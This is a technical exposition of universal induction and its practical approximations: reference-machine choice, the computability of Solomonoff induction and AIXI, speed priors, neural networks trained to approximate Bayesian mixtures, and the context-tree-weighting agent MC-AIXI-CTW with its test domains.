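In Bennett's alternative, the body fixes a finite vocabulary. Each term stands for a set of possible states of the world. A statement is a collection of terms that can be true together, and its length is the number of terms. For example, a door that is open or shut and a lamp that is on or off have four possible states between them. A robot with a door sensor and a lamp sensor needs two terms to state that the door is open and the lamp is on, while a robot with one detector for that combination needs only one.

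*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) considers the extreme case of a vocabulary with a term for every non-empty set of states, 15 in its example. Any statement can then be made with one term, so all statements are equally simple. On this view, differences in simplicity come from the vocabulary and not from the world. Bennett argues that simple theories still work because natural selection favours bodies in which the most versatile statements are also the short ones.

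We still have to choose a language despite the proof, because no robot has a term for every set of states. An even prior over infinitely many hypotheses is also impossible, because the weights must sum to at most one, so every prior favours some hypotheses over others. But Bennett is right that the world alone does not determine which ones. The forum post *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* makes a related complaint that universal induction scores the syntax of a hypothesis and ignores its content.

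Bennett would replace simplicity with weakness, which is the number of statements in the vocabulary that contain the given one. A weak hypothesis rules out little. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) describes a case with six complete descriptions of the world and two hypotheses that fit the examples. The shorter hypothesis has one term and holds in two of the descriptions, while the weaker has two terms and holds in four, so the choice depends on which measure is used. Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest fitting hypothesis has the best chance of staying correct when the task grows.

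The accompanying experiment used binary addition and multiplication, with four bits of input and four of output, which gives 16 correct strings for each operation. A program saw some of the strings and found the weakest and the shortest logical formulas that fitted them. It then used each formula to reconstruct the full set of strings with one bit missing from each. The table gives the share of trials in which the program got all 16 right.

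| Strings seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Bennett summarises this as 1.1 to 5 times the success rate. Both extremes come from the trials with six strings, where the difference for addition was within the margin of error and successes at multiplication were rare. With 10 or 14 strings, the success rate is 2 to 2.8 times as high, and the margins of error do not overlap.

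Weakness did better than length, but length was measured in only one language, propositional logic over eight bits, which has no instruction for addition. In a language that had one, the correct rule would be among the shortest. It seems fairer to read the experiment as showing how badly simplicity does in an unsuitable language. Weakness also depends on a language, because it counts statements in the agent's vocabulary. The assumption that all tasks are equally likely contradicts the universal prior, and trials on two arithmetical operations cannot settle which of the two suits a robot's surroundings.

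### Where a better language could come from

The traditional answer to such objections is to wait. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* defends the length of the shortest description as objective in the asymptotic sense, since the translator's length does not grow with the data. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, make it possible to estimate the wait for statistical models. For $n$ independent observations $X^n$, and under some regularity conditions, they prove that

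$$-\log M(X^n)\;\le\;nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1).$$

Here $nL_n(w_0)$ is the log-loss of the best parameter setting, and $\lambda$ is an effective parameter count. In an ordinary model, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, and $m$ is 1, which makes the third term vanish. The constant at the end includes the bits needed to describe the model, so it depends on the language. With 100 parameters, $\lambda\log_2 n$ reaches 1,000 bits only after about a million observations. Until then, a 1,000-bit difference between languages can add more to the total than learning all 100 parameters does.

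Some researchers have looked for a natural machine instead. In 2010, Markus Müller considered a process that moves at random from one universal machine to another, with moves more likely when the translator between them is short. He would favour the machines on which the process spends most of its time. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because the process has no stationary distribution and so never settles. Requiring short translators to and from some trusted machine only moves the problem to choosing that machine. The seven-bit example also suggests that short translators are not enough for an agent that acts.

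Learning the prior from earlier data is more practical. After a Bayesian mixture has processed one record, its updated weights serve as the prior for the next, and the error bound covers both records together. A robot that starts with the logs of earlier robots can therefore make many of its mistakes on those logs, before it acts. Training a neural network on the output of random programs can also supply a prior. However, old data cannot change the relative weights that the reference machine gave to hypotheses that make the same predictions on all the logs.

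Potapov and Rodionov welcome the bias. They want an agent that can learn any computable regularity but is biased towards our world, so they propose learning part of the language as a "representation", a program $S$ that rebuilds each item in a collection, such as an image, from a short description of its regular part and its noise. Suppose 1,000 images share 50,000 bits of structure and each has 2,000 bits of its own. Describing them separately takes 52 million bits, while stating the shared structure once takes 2.05 million in total. Moving to another reference machine adds the translator to $S$ once and leaves the descriptions of individual images unchanged.

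A representation also shortens the search for models. If ten segments of the history each need a 20-bit model, a joint search must cover $2^{200}$ combinations, but ten separate searches cover only about ten million candidates in all. Potapov and Rodionov acknowledge that an agent isn't given the division into segments, and that separate models cannot predict the next segment without a higher-level model to connect them. They report no experiments and leave representations for actions as an open problem.

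### What a computer can approach

No choice of language makes the predictor $M$ computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof. Suppose a program could compute $M$. Then another program could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which $M$ gives a probability of at most one half. $M$ would give the first $t$ symbols a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But the sequence would be computable, so by dominance this probability could never fall below some fixed positive weight. This is a contradiction, because $2^{-t}$ falls below any fixed positive weight when $t$ is large enough.

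A computer can still approach $M(x)$ from below, by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. A forecast is the ratio of two such sums, so its estimate can move up as well as down, but it converges. Such functions are limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of answers that approach the right one, though in general nobody can tell how close the current answer is. If the mixture excludes all programs that eventually stop printing, which is a plausible improvement, its forecasts are no longer limit computable, at least on some machines.

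AIXI with an unlimited future and discounted rewards, as originally defined, is not limit computable either. Leike and Hutter (2015) give two reasons in *On the Computability of AIXI*. First, if two actions are equally good, their estimated values may keep overtaking each other, so the agent's choice may never settle. Second, the definition counts reward only from futures in which percepts continue forever, and no converging series of estimates can determine in general whether they will.

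Both causes have remedies. The agent can accept any action whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, it could keep its current choice until another action's estimate is better by more than 0.005, so it would switch only finitely often. It can also count each reward as it arrives, whether or not more percepts follow. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI becomes limit computable with both changes. Their result still doesn't bound how long the computation takes to settle on an action, so a robot may have to act before it does.

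### What a time limit costs

Hutter designed AIXI*tl* so that its calculation finishes. It considers every program of at most $l$ bits that proposes an action and estimates the reward the program would earn. A program could get its action chosen by overestimating its reward, so AIXI*tl* first searches all proofs up to some length $l_P$ and keeps only the programs proved never to overestimate. Before each action, it runs each remaining program for $t$ computer steps, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these guaranteed estimates, it does at least as well as any agent within the same limits that has a proof of length at most $l_P$ that it never overestimates its reward.

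The proof search runs once and takes on the order of $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$ computer steps, and each action then takes on the order of $t\,2^l$. With programs of up to 100 bits and 1,000 steps for each, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 40 million years per action. With 40 bits and a million steps, it would need about a second, but a 40-bit program is only as long as five characters of text. The choice of language therefore also affects computing time. If a good agent's program is 1,000 bits longer on the chosen machine, AIXI*tl* needs $2^{1000}$ times as long to include it.

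Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, keeps the Bayesian mixture but gives slow programs less weight. Filan, Leike and Hutter analysed a variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016):

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit. A 100-bit program that takes $2^{20}$ steps, about a million, gets a weight of $2^{-120}$, while a 110-bit program that takes 32 steps gets $2^{-115}$.

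The penalty makes the prior computable, because all programs slower than $T$ steps together contribute at most $1/T$, and a computer can leave them out once $T$ is large enough. But the probability of a string of $n$ bits can be as small as roughly $2^{-n}$, so $T$ has to be larger than $2^n$, which is already over 1,000 for ten bits. A program can read up to $T$ bits in $T$ steps, which leaves as many as $2^T$ programs to try. Filan and colleagues prove that the prior can be computed in doubly exponential time but not in polynomial time.

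The speed prior predicts well when a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. If a deterministic sequence's program needs $n^3$ steps to output $n$ symbols, the time penalty adds only about 60 bits to the bound on log-loss over a million symbols. If the program needs $2^n$ steps, the penalty adds a bit for every symbol, and the bound is no better than the loss from random guessing.

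## Train a neural network to approximate universal induction

AIXI*tl* repeats an enormous search before every action. A designer can instead do most of the computing in advance by training a neural network on sequences from many sources until its forecasts come close to those of a Bayesian mixture over those sources. Each forecast then takes one pass through the network. Researchers call this amortised Bayesian prediction because the computation done in training is spread over all the later forecasts.

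### Why log-loss training produces a mixture

Each training step picks a source at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the network's parameters to slightly reduce its log-loss on that sequence. The network receives the symbols but no label for the source.

If the sources are the three coins from the drawer, then of all the training sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, heads, about 1 per cent come from the 0.1 coin, 46 per cent from the fair coin and 53 per cent from the 0.9 coin. These shares equal the mixture's weights after the same four tosses. The next toss lands heads in 71.1 per cent of these sequences, so a forecast of 0.711 has the lowest average log-loss on them. The same reasoning applies to every other history, so a network with the lowest possible loss must always give the mixture's forecast, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

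Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, give the general argument. If the designer picks source $\nu$ with probability $w_\nu$, the training sequences follow the mixture $\xi=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$. On such sequences, the average log-loss of any predictor $\rho$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[-\log_2\rho(x)\big]=H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

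The entropy $H(\xi)$ is the loss that no predictor can avoid. The relative entropy $D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$ is never negative, and is zero only if $\rho=\xi$. The mixture $\xi$ is therefore the only optimum, and its prior is how often each source appears in training. A real network reaches this optimum only if some setting of its parameters reproduces the mixture and training finds that setting, and the argument guarantees neither condition.

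The designer can then freeze the parameters, and the network will still adapt to whichever coin generates the sequence. This is known as in-context learning. The same parameters serve every sequence, so they cannot record which coin is in use, and the network has to infer this from its context. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, updates an internal state after each symbol, while a Transformer uses a window of recent symbols. Either can keep the equivalent of a count of heads and tails, which the fixed parameters turn into a forecast. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review experiments in which Mikulik and colleagues found such counts in the internal states of trained LSTMs.

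In 2023, Genewein and colleagues proved that a model without memory, whose forecasts ignore earlier symbols, cannot in general approach the mixture, however much capacity it has. With the three coins, the best such model always forecasts 0.5. Its loss is on average 0.354 bits per toss higher than that of someone who knows the coin, while the mixture's excess loss per toss shrinks to zero.

The same paper tested networks on coins whose bias changes at moments the network cannot observe. For some distributions of the change times, an exact algorithm can compute the mixture. The difference in total log-loss between the frozen networks and the exact algorithm over 256 tosses was on the order of 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits. The networks also acquired the prior implied by their training data, so those trained on one distribution of change times predicted less well on another, as the exact algorithm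 does.

### Random programs as training data

A network trained on coins approximates a mixture over coins, so to approximate universal induction, a network has to be trained on the output of programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train networks in this way on the output of a universal machine. Nobody can compute $M$, but one can sample from it by feeding random bits to a universal machine. Because some programs run forever, Grau-Moya and colleagues limited the programs' length, running time and output. They proved that the sampled distribution approaches $M$ as these limits grow.

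The machine, BrainPhoque, runs a programming language with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps on 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols. The networks were Transformers, LSTMs, plain recurrent networks and two recurrent designs with an added stack or tape for storage, each in three sizes. Every network trained for 500,000 steps on 128 sequences at a time, or 64 million sequences in all.

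Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on sources for which an exact answer exists, because the exact universal mixture isn't available for comparison. In a variable-order Markov source, the next symbol depends on a few preceding symbols, and the number that matter depends on which symbols they are. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact mixture over such sources. The largest Transformers and LSTMs matched it, and smaller networks did worse.

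For the random programs, the researchers calculated an upper bound on the universal predictor's log-loss from a shortened version of each generating program. All the networks had a log-loss below this bound, but the bound is loose, so this does not show that any network is close to $M$. Transfer to other data was modest. Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings and binary addition, and LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources.

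Networks that match the mixture on data like their training data can still fail on other data. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of 1,024. The Transformers deteriorated soon after symbol 256, with errors often ten times those of the other networks. The LSTMs performed best. In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues suggest that the Transformers failed because they mark each symbol's position with a code and had not been trained on the codes for later positions. Context tree weighting has no such limit. A robot that runs all day will soon exceed any fixed training length, so its designer needs to test how well the network predicts beyond that length.

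Most random programs also make poor training data. Only about one in 5,000 printed anything other than a regular pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues collected these interesting programs, recorded which instructions tended to follow which, and used that record to sample new programs. This raised the share of interesting programs from 0.02 to 2.5 per cent, a 137-fold gain by their count, although they had not yet retrained their networks on the result. They proved that such skewed sampling still gives a universal prior. The main condition is that every finite program keeps a positive probability. In the proof, they construct a second universal machine whose ordinary prior equals the skewed one. Choosing how to sample programs therefore amounts to choosing a reference machine, and it has the same drawbacks as before.

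### Learned programs and natural data

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, let one network write the programs while another learns to predict their output. The writer earns a reward when its program would push the learner's parameters along the line they have recently been moving along, which suggests structure that the learner can pick up. The researchers first considered rewarding output that is hard to predict, but random bytes always stay hard to predict and the learner gains nothing from them. Neither network trained on natural data, though the researchers used test losses on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

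The learner's forecasts of unfamiliar text, images and music improved steadily with more computing. A learner trained on programs from a fixed universal prior improved much more slowly and showed little in-context learning. In 164 million programs from the fixed prior, Cowsik and colleagues found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The writer produced all of these within 512 rounds, while the fixed prior would need more than 53,000 rounds on average. A real training run may therefore gain little from sampling a universal prior, even though the proof that this works in the limit still holds. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to large ones.

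In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues argue that large language models are also amortised Bayesian predictors, with a prior set by their training text. Their evidence includes how well these models compress data, which log-loss measures. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on text, compressed images to 48.0 per cent of their original size, compared with 61.7 per cent for PNG. It compressed speech to 21.0 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for FLAC. These figures exclude the model's parameters. Including them brings the total to 140 times the size of the original data.

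Only large models seem able to compress unfamiliar kinds of data. A text-trained Transformer with 3.2 million parameters more than doubled the size of the images and speech it was meant to compress. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* that small models can compress several kinds of data well if they train on all of them, but generally transfer weakly to a kind they have not seen. A robot with a small on-board network therefore probably needs training data from each of its sensors.

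Language models also fail one test of Bayesian behaviour. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's next forecast must on average equal the current one. With the three coins, the forecast starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.713 after heads or 0.287 after tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. Falck and colleagues, whose work the review discusses, found systematic violations of this rule in large language models. These violations mean that the models are not exact mixtures, but they don't contradict the proof above, which applies only to a network that has reached the optimum.

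Training can also replace some of the search that planning normally requires. The review describes a Transformer with 270 million parameters that learned from a chess engine's evaluations of 530 million positions. It reached a tournament rating of 2299 without looking ahead, while the engine reached 2711 with 50 milliseconds per move.

### What a small gap can hide

Li and Teng's bound for approximate mixtures also covers trained networks. If the gap in log-loss between a network $\rho$ and the exact mixture is $\eta=D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$ bits per sequence, the network's total expected squared error on a source $\mu$ with weight $w$ in the training mixture is at most

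$$\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The factor in front is about 1.10. The $\log_2(1/w)$ term also appears in the exact mixture's bound, while $\eta/w$ comes from the approximation. By dominance, a history can be up to $1/w$ times as common under $\mu$ as in the training data. An error after a history that is rare in the training data may therefore add almost nothing to the training loss and still occur every time $\mu$ is the source.

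For a source with weight $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the exact mixture's total error is at most 13.9. With a gap of 0.01 bits, similar to the gap in the experiments with changing coins, $\eta/w$ is 10,486 and the approximation's bound is about 11,500. The total error over 256 binary symbols cannot exceed 512, so the approximation's bound does not constrain it at that length.

To show that the large term is unavoidable, Li and Teng change a predictor's forecasts only after a rare prefix. For example, suppose there are $2^{20}$ equally likely worlds, each of which opens with its own 20-bit string and then follows a fixed sequence. The exact mixture forecasts 0.5 for each of the first 20 bits, for a total squared error of 10, and then predicts perfectly. An altered predictor does the same, except that after one particular opening it forecasts 0.5 for each of the next 10,485 symbols. Each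 altered forecast adds one bit of log-loss, but only one training sequence in $2^{20}$ has that opening, so the average loss rises by just under 0.01 bits. In the affected world, each altered forecast adds 0.5 to the squared error, which reaches a total of about 5,250.

For the universal mixture, $w$ is roughly $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit of program adds 0.69 to the exact predictor's bound but doubles the $\eta/w$ term. For a source with a 100-bit program, $\eta$ would have to be below about $10^{-28}$ bits to keep that term no larger than the exact predictor's bound. This is a worst case, and Li and Teng do not show that ordinary training leaves errors in such places. But log-loss only weakly penalizes such errors, because it weights each mistake by how often its history occurs.

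If each source appears as often as it did in training, the predictor's expected error exceeds the exact mixture's by at most $\eta\ln 2$, or 0.007. The altered predictor above stays within this bound, because an extra error of 5,242 in one world out of $2^{20}$ adds 0.005 on average.

An agent can easily end up in the equivalent of that one world. A household robot may spend its whole working life in one house, even if houses like it made up a millionth of its training data. It can also walk into an unusual situation through its own actions. Li and Teng cover the range between average and worst case with a factor $C$, the largest ratio between how often the agent meets a source and how often the source appeared in training. They compare the network with an exact mixture that uses the new frequencies as its prior, and bound the excess error by

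$$\ln 2\,\Big(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\Big)^2.$$

| Largest increase in a source's frequency, $C$ | Bound on the excess error, with $\eta=0.01$ |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (same as in training) | 0.007 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 27.7 |
| 10,000 | 129 |
| $2^{20}$ (always the one-in-a-million source) | 7,900 |

The last row improves on the earlier bound of 11,500 for the same situation. For a source that never appeared in training, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

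The result also makes the choice of reference machine matter more. If translators between two machines take $c$ bits, $C$ can be as large as $4^c$. With ten-bit translators, $C$ can reach $2^{20}$, and the bound is again 7,900. For an exact predictor with the same mismatch, the bound is 13.9.

### Putting rare situations into the training data

A designer who knows which situations matter can train the network on them more often. If a family of sources gets a share $\lambda$ of the training data, $C$ is at most $1/\lambda$ for that family, however rare it was before. Raising the one-in-a-million source to 1 per cent of the data lowers its bound from 7,900 to 8.9, provided the network stays within 0.01 bits of the new mixture, which may take more training. The shares must sum to one, so at most 100 unrelated situations can get 1 per cent each, and the designer has to foresee each of them.

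Another approach is to change what training minimises. If the designer can label the training sources by category, Li and Teng suggest minimising the excess loss in the worst category. The error within a category then depends on the gap measured there, without dividing by the category's share of the data, and the trained network doesn't need the labels. Without labels, training can minimise the average of a higher power of each sequence's log-loss, which penalises rare, very large losses more heavily. With squares, the $\eta/w$ term becomes $\sqrt{\eta/w}$, but $\eta$ now measures the gap in the squared loss, and the bound gains a term that grows slowly with the length of the sequence. Li and Teng give proofs for both methods but no experiments.

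Collecting more data of the same kind also helps eventually. Li and Teng prove that the part of the average error caused by having only $m$ training sequences shrinks exponentially with $m$, but the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If that probability is $2^{-20}$, the exponential begins to take effect only after more than 500 billion sequences.

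A robot already in use can train further on the data it encounters. If it trains only on new data, Li and Teng's theorem gives no guarantee for the old sources. If it trains on equal parts old and new data, $C$ is at most 2 and the bound is 0.9 for both. With 90 per cent new data, the bound is 3.2 for the old sources and 0.2 for the new ones. These figures again assume a gap of 0.01 bits after the extra training. That is a strong assumption, because some networks gradually lose the ability to learn.

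Experiments also favour mixing over separate stages. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, trained language models on artificial sequences or computer code before natural text. The artificial sequences included nested brackets and the output of randomly generated cellular automata, but not random programs for a universal machine. The models lost what they had learned in the first stage once training moved on to text. Interleaving the earlier data with text prevented this, but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of text.

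With the same total computing, no artificial first stage beat training only on natural text, even when the model had to reread the same 100 million tokens (word fragments). When the first stage used extra computing, the brackets and automata helped with 50 and 100 million tokens of text, but not with a billion. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) had reported more encouraging results: training on the output of random computations led to faster learning and better generalisation on real-world data. For a robot with few recordings, artificial data may therefore be worth the extra computing, but the designer should compare it with further training on the recordings themselves.

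Artificial data is also limited in what it can teach. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns common to many sources, such as copying and recursion, from facts about a particular world, which a network can learn only from that world. Training on random programs might prepare a robot to recognise that a sequence of rooms repeats, but the robot would still have to learn where its charger is from its own surroundings.

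## Choose which part of the past to predict from

No complete history occurs twice, so a practical predictor has to condition on some part of the past, called its context. A long context separates situations that need different forecasts, but leaves fewer past cases of each. Context tree weighting, which supplied the exact answers for Markov sources in the previous section, averages over all context lengths up to a maximum. The first practical agent that directly approximated AIXI used context tree weighting as its model of the world.

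### Learning one probability

For every context, context tree weighting stores a Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, the rule that learned the biases in the coin-swap example. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, its forecast for a one is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$. The estimator is itself a Bayesian mixture. It averages over every bias $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with a prior density proportional to $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$, which favours biases near the two ends. Multiplying the successive forecasts gives the probability of a whole string, and only the two counts matter:

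$$P_{\mathrm{kt}}(a,b)=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac32\cdots(a-\tfrac12)\;\times\;\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac32\cdots(b-\tfrac12)}{(a+b)!}.$$

Four zeros in a row, for example, have probability ½ × ¾ × ⅚ × ⅞, or 0.273.

The coins with uniformly drawn biases required a different rule, $(b+1)/(a+b+2)$, known as the Laplace estimator. It needs 10.0 bits in total for 1,000 zeros in a row, while the KT estimator needs 5.8. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995) point out in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* that the KT estimator has a bound on excess loss that is the same for every bias, and that the Laplace estimator has no such bound. The difference matters here because the next bit is often almost certain given a long context.

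### Averaging over trees

A prediction suffix tree specifies how far back to look. In an example from Willems and colleagues, if the last bit was a 1, the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.1. If the last bit was a 0, the prediction also depends on the bit before it, and the probability of a 1 is 0.3 after 10 and 0.5 after 00. The tree has three contexts of different lengths, and a KT estimator in each can learn its probability from data.

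Usually nobody knows the right tree. Earlier methods picked one from the data, which required settings that made no difference in the long run but could matter a great deal for sequences of realistic length. Willems and colleagues averaged over all trees up to a maximum depth $D$ instead. Their algorithm keeps a full binary tree with a node for every context $s$ of at most $D$ bits. Each node counts the zeros and ones that have followed its context, and computes a weighted probability

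$$P_w(s)=\tfrac12\,P_{\mathrm{kt}}(a_s,b_s)+\tfrac12\,P_w(0s)\,P_w(1s).$$

The first term models all the bits that followed $s$ as tosses of one coin. The second splits those bits between the longer contexts $0s$ and $1s$, according to the bit that came before $s$. At depth $D$ no further split is possible, so $P_w$ equals $P_{\mathrm{kt}}$. The value at the top of the tree is the probability of the whole sequence, and dividing it by the top value before the latest bit was added gives the forecast probability of that bit.

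If the sequence 01010101 comes after a 1 and the maximum depth is one, the top node contains four zeros and four ones, which have a KT probability of 0.00107. A split puts the four zeros, which all follow a 1, in one node and the four ones, which all follow a 0, in another. Each of these nodes has a KT probability of 0.273, and their product is 0.0748. The average of 0.00107 and 0.0748 is 0.0379, and the split accounts for 98.6 per cent of it.

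| Bits seen | Probability without the split | Probability with the split | Weight of the split | Forecast that the next bit is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 01 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 66.7% | 0.667 |
| 0101 | 0.0234 | 0.141 | 85.7% | 0.786 |
| 010101 | 0.00488 | 0.0977 | 95.2% | 0.857 |
| 01010101 | 0.00107 | 0.0748 | 98.6% | 0.894 |

The average has a log-loss of 4.72 bits on the eight symbols. The split alone would have had 3.74, and the single coin 9.87.

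The same recursion covers every possible tree at greater depths, because multiplying the two branches' averages pairs every subtree on one side with every subtree on the other. With a maximum depth of two there are five trees. The one that never splits has a prior weight of 1/2, and the other four have 1/8 each. In general, a tree's weight is $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is its number of nodes, not counting leaves at the maximum depth. *bacontrees* (2026), which describes a software package for such models, gives an equivalent rule that multiplies 1/4 for each context that stops short of the maximum depth by 1/2 for each that reaches it, then rescales the result. Larger trees get less weight, much as longer programs do in universal induction.

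With a maximum depth of 32, the number of trees has about 760 million digits. But a new bit changes the counts only at the 33 nodes whose context matches the most recent bits. The computation per step therefore grows in proportion to the depth and doesn't depend on the length of the sequence so far.

Willems and colleagues also bound the loss. Compared with somebody who knows a tree with $|S|$ contexts and all its probabilities, the algorithm loses at most

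$$\Gamma+|S|\left(\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n}{|S|}+1\right)$$

bits on any sequence of $n\ge|S|$ symbols, plus up to two bits if the forecasts drive a data compressor. For the three-context tree above, with a maximum depth of three and 10,000 symbols, finding the tree costs 5 bits and learning its probabilities 20.6. For large $n$, this growth matches a lower bound that Jorma Rissanen proved in 1984, so no other method can do substantially better on trees in general.

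### Adding actions

An agent's history includes its own actions, which it doesn't need to predict because it chooses them. Veness and colleagues therefore append each action's bits to the history without updating any counts. Those bits then become part of the context for predicting the next percept.

Suppose a lamp lights exactly when a robot presses a switch, and the robot presses it on four of eight steps. With the latest action as a one-bit context, the counts are the same as for 01010101. The lamp is on four times and off four times overall, but always on after a press and always off otherwise. The split again holds 98.6 per cent of the weight. The predicted probability that the lamp will light is 0.894 if the robot presses the switch and 0.106 if it does not, which is the kind of comparison a planner needs.

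Counting the agent's own actions as evidence would be a mistake. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* warns that a predictor that does not distinguish actions from observations can suffer from self-delusion. Suppose a model has learned from recordings of an expert who usually opens the door with gold behind it. If the agent opens a door at random and the model treats that choice as the expert's, the model will predict that the gold is probably behind that door.

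### MC-AIXI-CTW

The agent that Veness and colleagues built on this model is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW and first circulated in 2009. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) described a version with a single context tree, and the full journal article of 2011 introduced a better version.

A single tree has trouble with percepts of several bits. The same recent bits can come before the third bit of an observation at one moment and the first bit of a reward at another, and the tree would count both cases together. In the later version, called factored, each percept bit has its own tree. The tree for bit $i$ uses the last $D+i-1$ bits, so every tree has the same $D$ bits of history plus the earlier bits of the current percept. For a percept of 24 bits and a depth of 96, the program updates about 2,600 nodes at each step.

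Context trees supply the forecasts in the AIXI formula, but an exhaustive search through future actions and percepts still takes too much computation. Veness and colleagues replaced it with Monte Carlo tree search, which had already done well in computer Go. Each simulation starts from the present and moves down a search tree of imagined actions and percepts, with the percepts sampled from the context trees' forecasts. When the simulation reaches a history that the search tree does not yet contain, the program adds it and then picks random actions until it reaches the lookahead limit. It then adds up the rewards and updates the average at every node along the way.

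Within the search tree, the program picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward after taking $a$ in history $h$, and $m(\beta-\alpha)$ scales it by the number of remaining steps and the range of rewards. $T$ counts visits, and $C$ sets how much to favour rarely tried actions. Suppose 90 of 100 visits went to an action with a scaled average of 0.6 and the other ten to one with 0.5. With $C=0.5$, the scores are 0.71 and 0.84, so the next simulation tries the second action. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to those of a full search.

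During a simulation, the context trees also learn from the imagined percepts, as they would from real ones, and the program undoes these updates afterwards. In principle, learning during the simulation lets the agent value an experiment for its information, as in the example with three coins. But in the tests the agent looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few for most experiments to prove useful. It therefore also takes random actions, with a probability that declines over time.

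Veness and colleagues prove that the forecasts become accurate if the environment is stationary, it depends only on a limited number of recent steps, and the context is deep enough. Under these conditions, the total expected squared error grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. They argue that if the agent can also recover from any mistake, its average reward should approach the best achievable, but they acknowledge that this argument is not completely rigorous.

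### Nine test domains

The agent starts each test without being told the rules. In the one-dimensional maze, it has to find the one rewarding cell among four, and every observation is the same. In the cheese maze, a mouse looks for cheese but sees only the walls next to itself. In the 4 × 4 grid, the agent is rewarded for reaching one corner and is then moved to a random cell, and its observations are again uninformative. In Tiger, gold is behind one of two doors and a tiger is behind the other. Listening lowers the reward by 1 and gives the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up to open a door.

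Three domains are games against a fixed opponent. The tic-tac-toe opponent moves at random. The rock-paper-scissors opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise picks at random. Kuhn poker uses a deck of three cards, and the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy against which the agent can win at most 1/18 of a chip per round on average. The ninth domain is a version of Pacman in which the player sees only part of the maze.

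The table shows each domain's encoding and what the agent needed to play near-optimally. Dividing the context depth by the bits per step gives the number of past steps the context covers.

| Domain | Bits per step: action + observation + reward | Context depth in bits | Steps covered | Experience in steps | Search time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-d maze | 1 + 1 + 1 | 32 | 10.7 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
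| Cheese maze | 2 + 4 + 5 | 96 | 8.7 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 2 + 2 + 7 | 96 | 8.7 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 2 + 3 + 8 | 96 | 7.4 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 2 + 1 + 1 | 96 | 24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4 + 18 + 3 | 64 | 2.6 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 2 + 2 + 2 | 32 | 5.3 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | 1 + 4 + 3 | 42 | 5.3 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |
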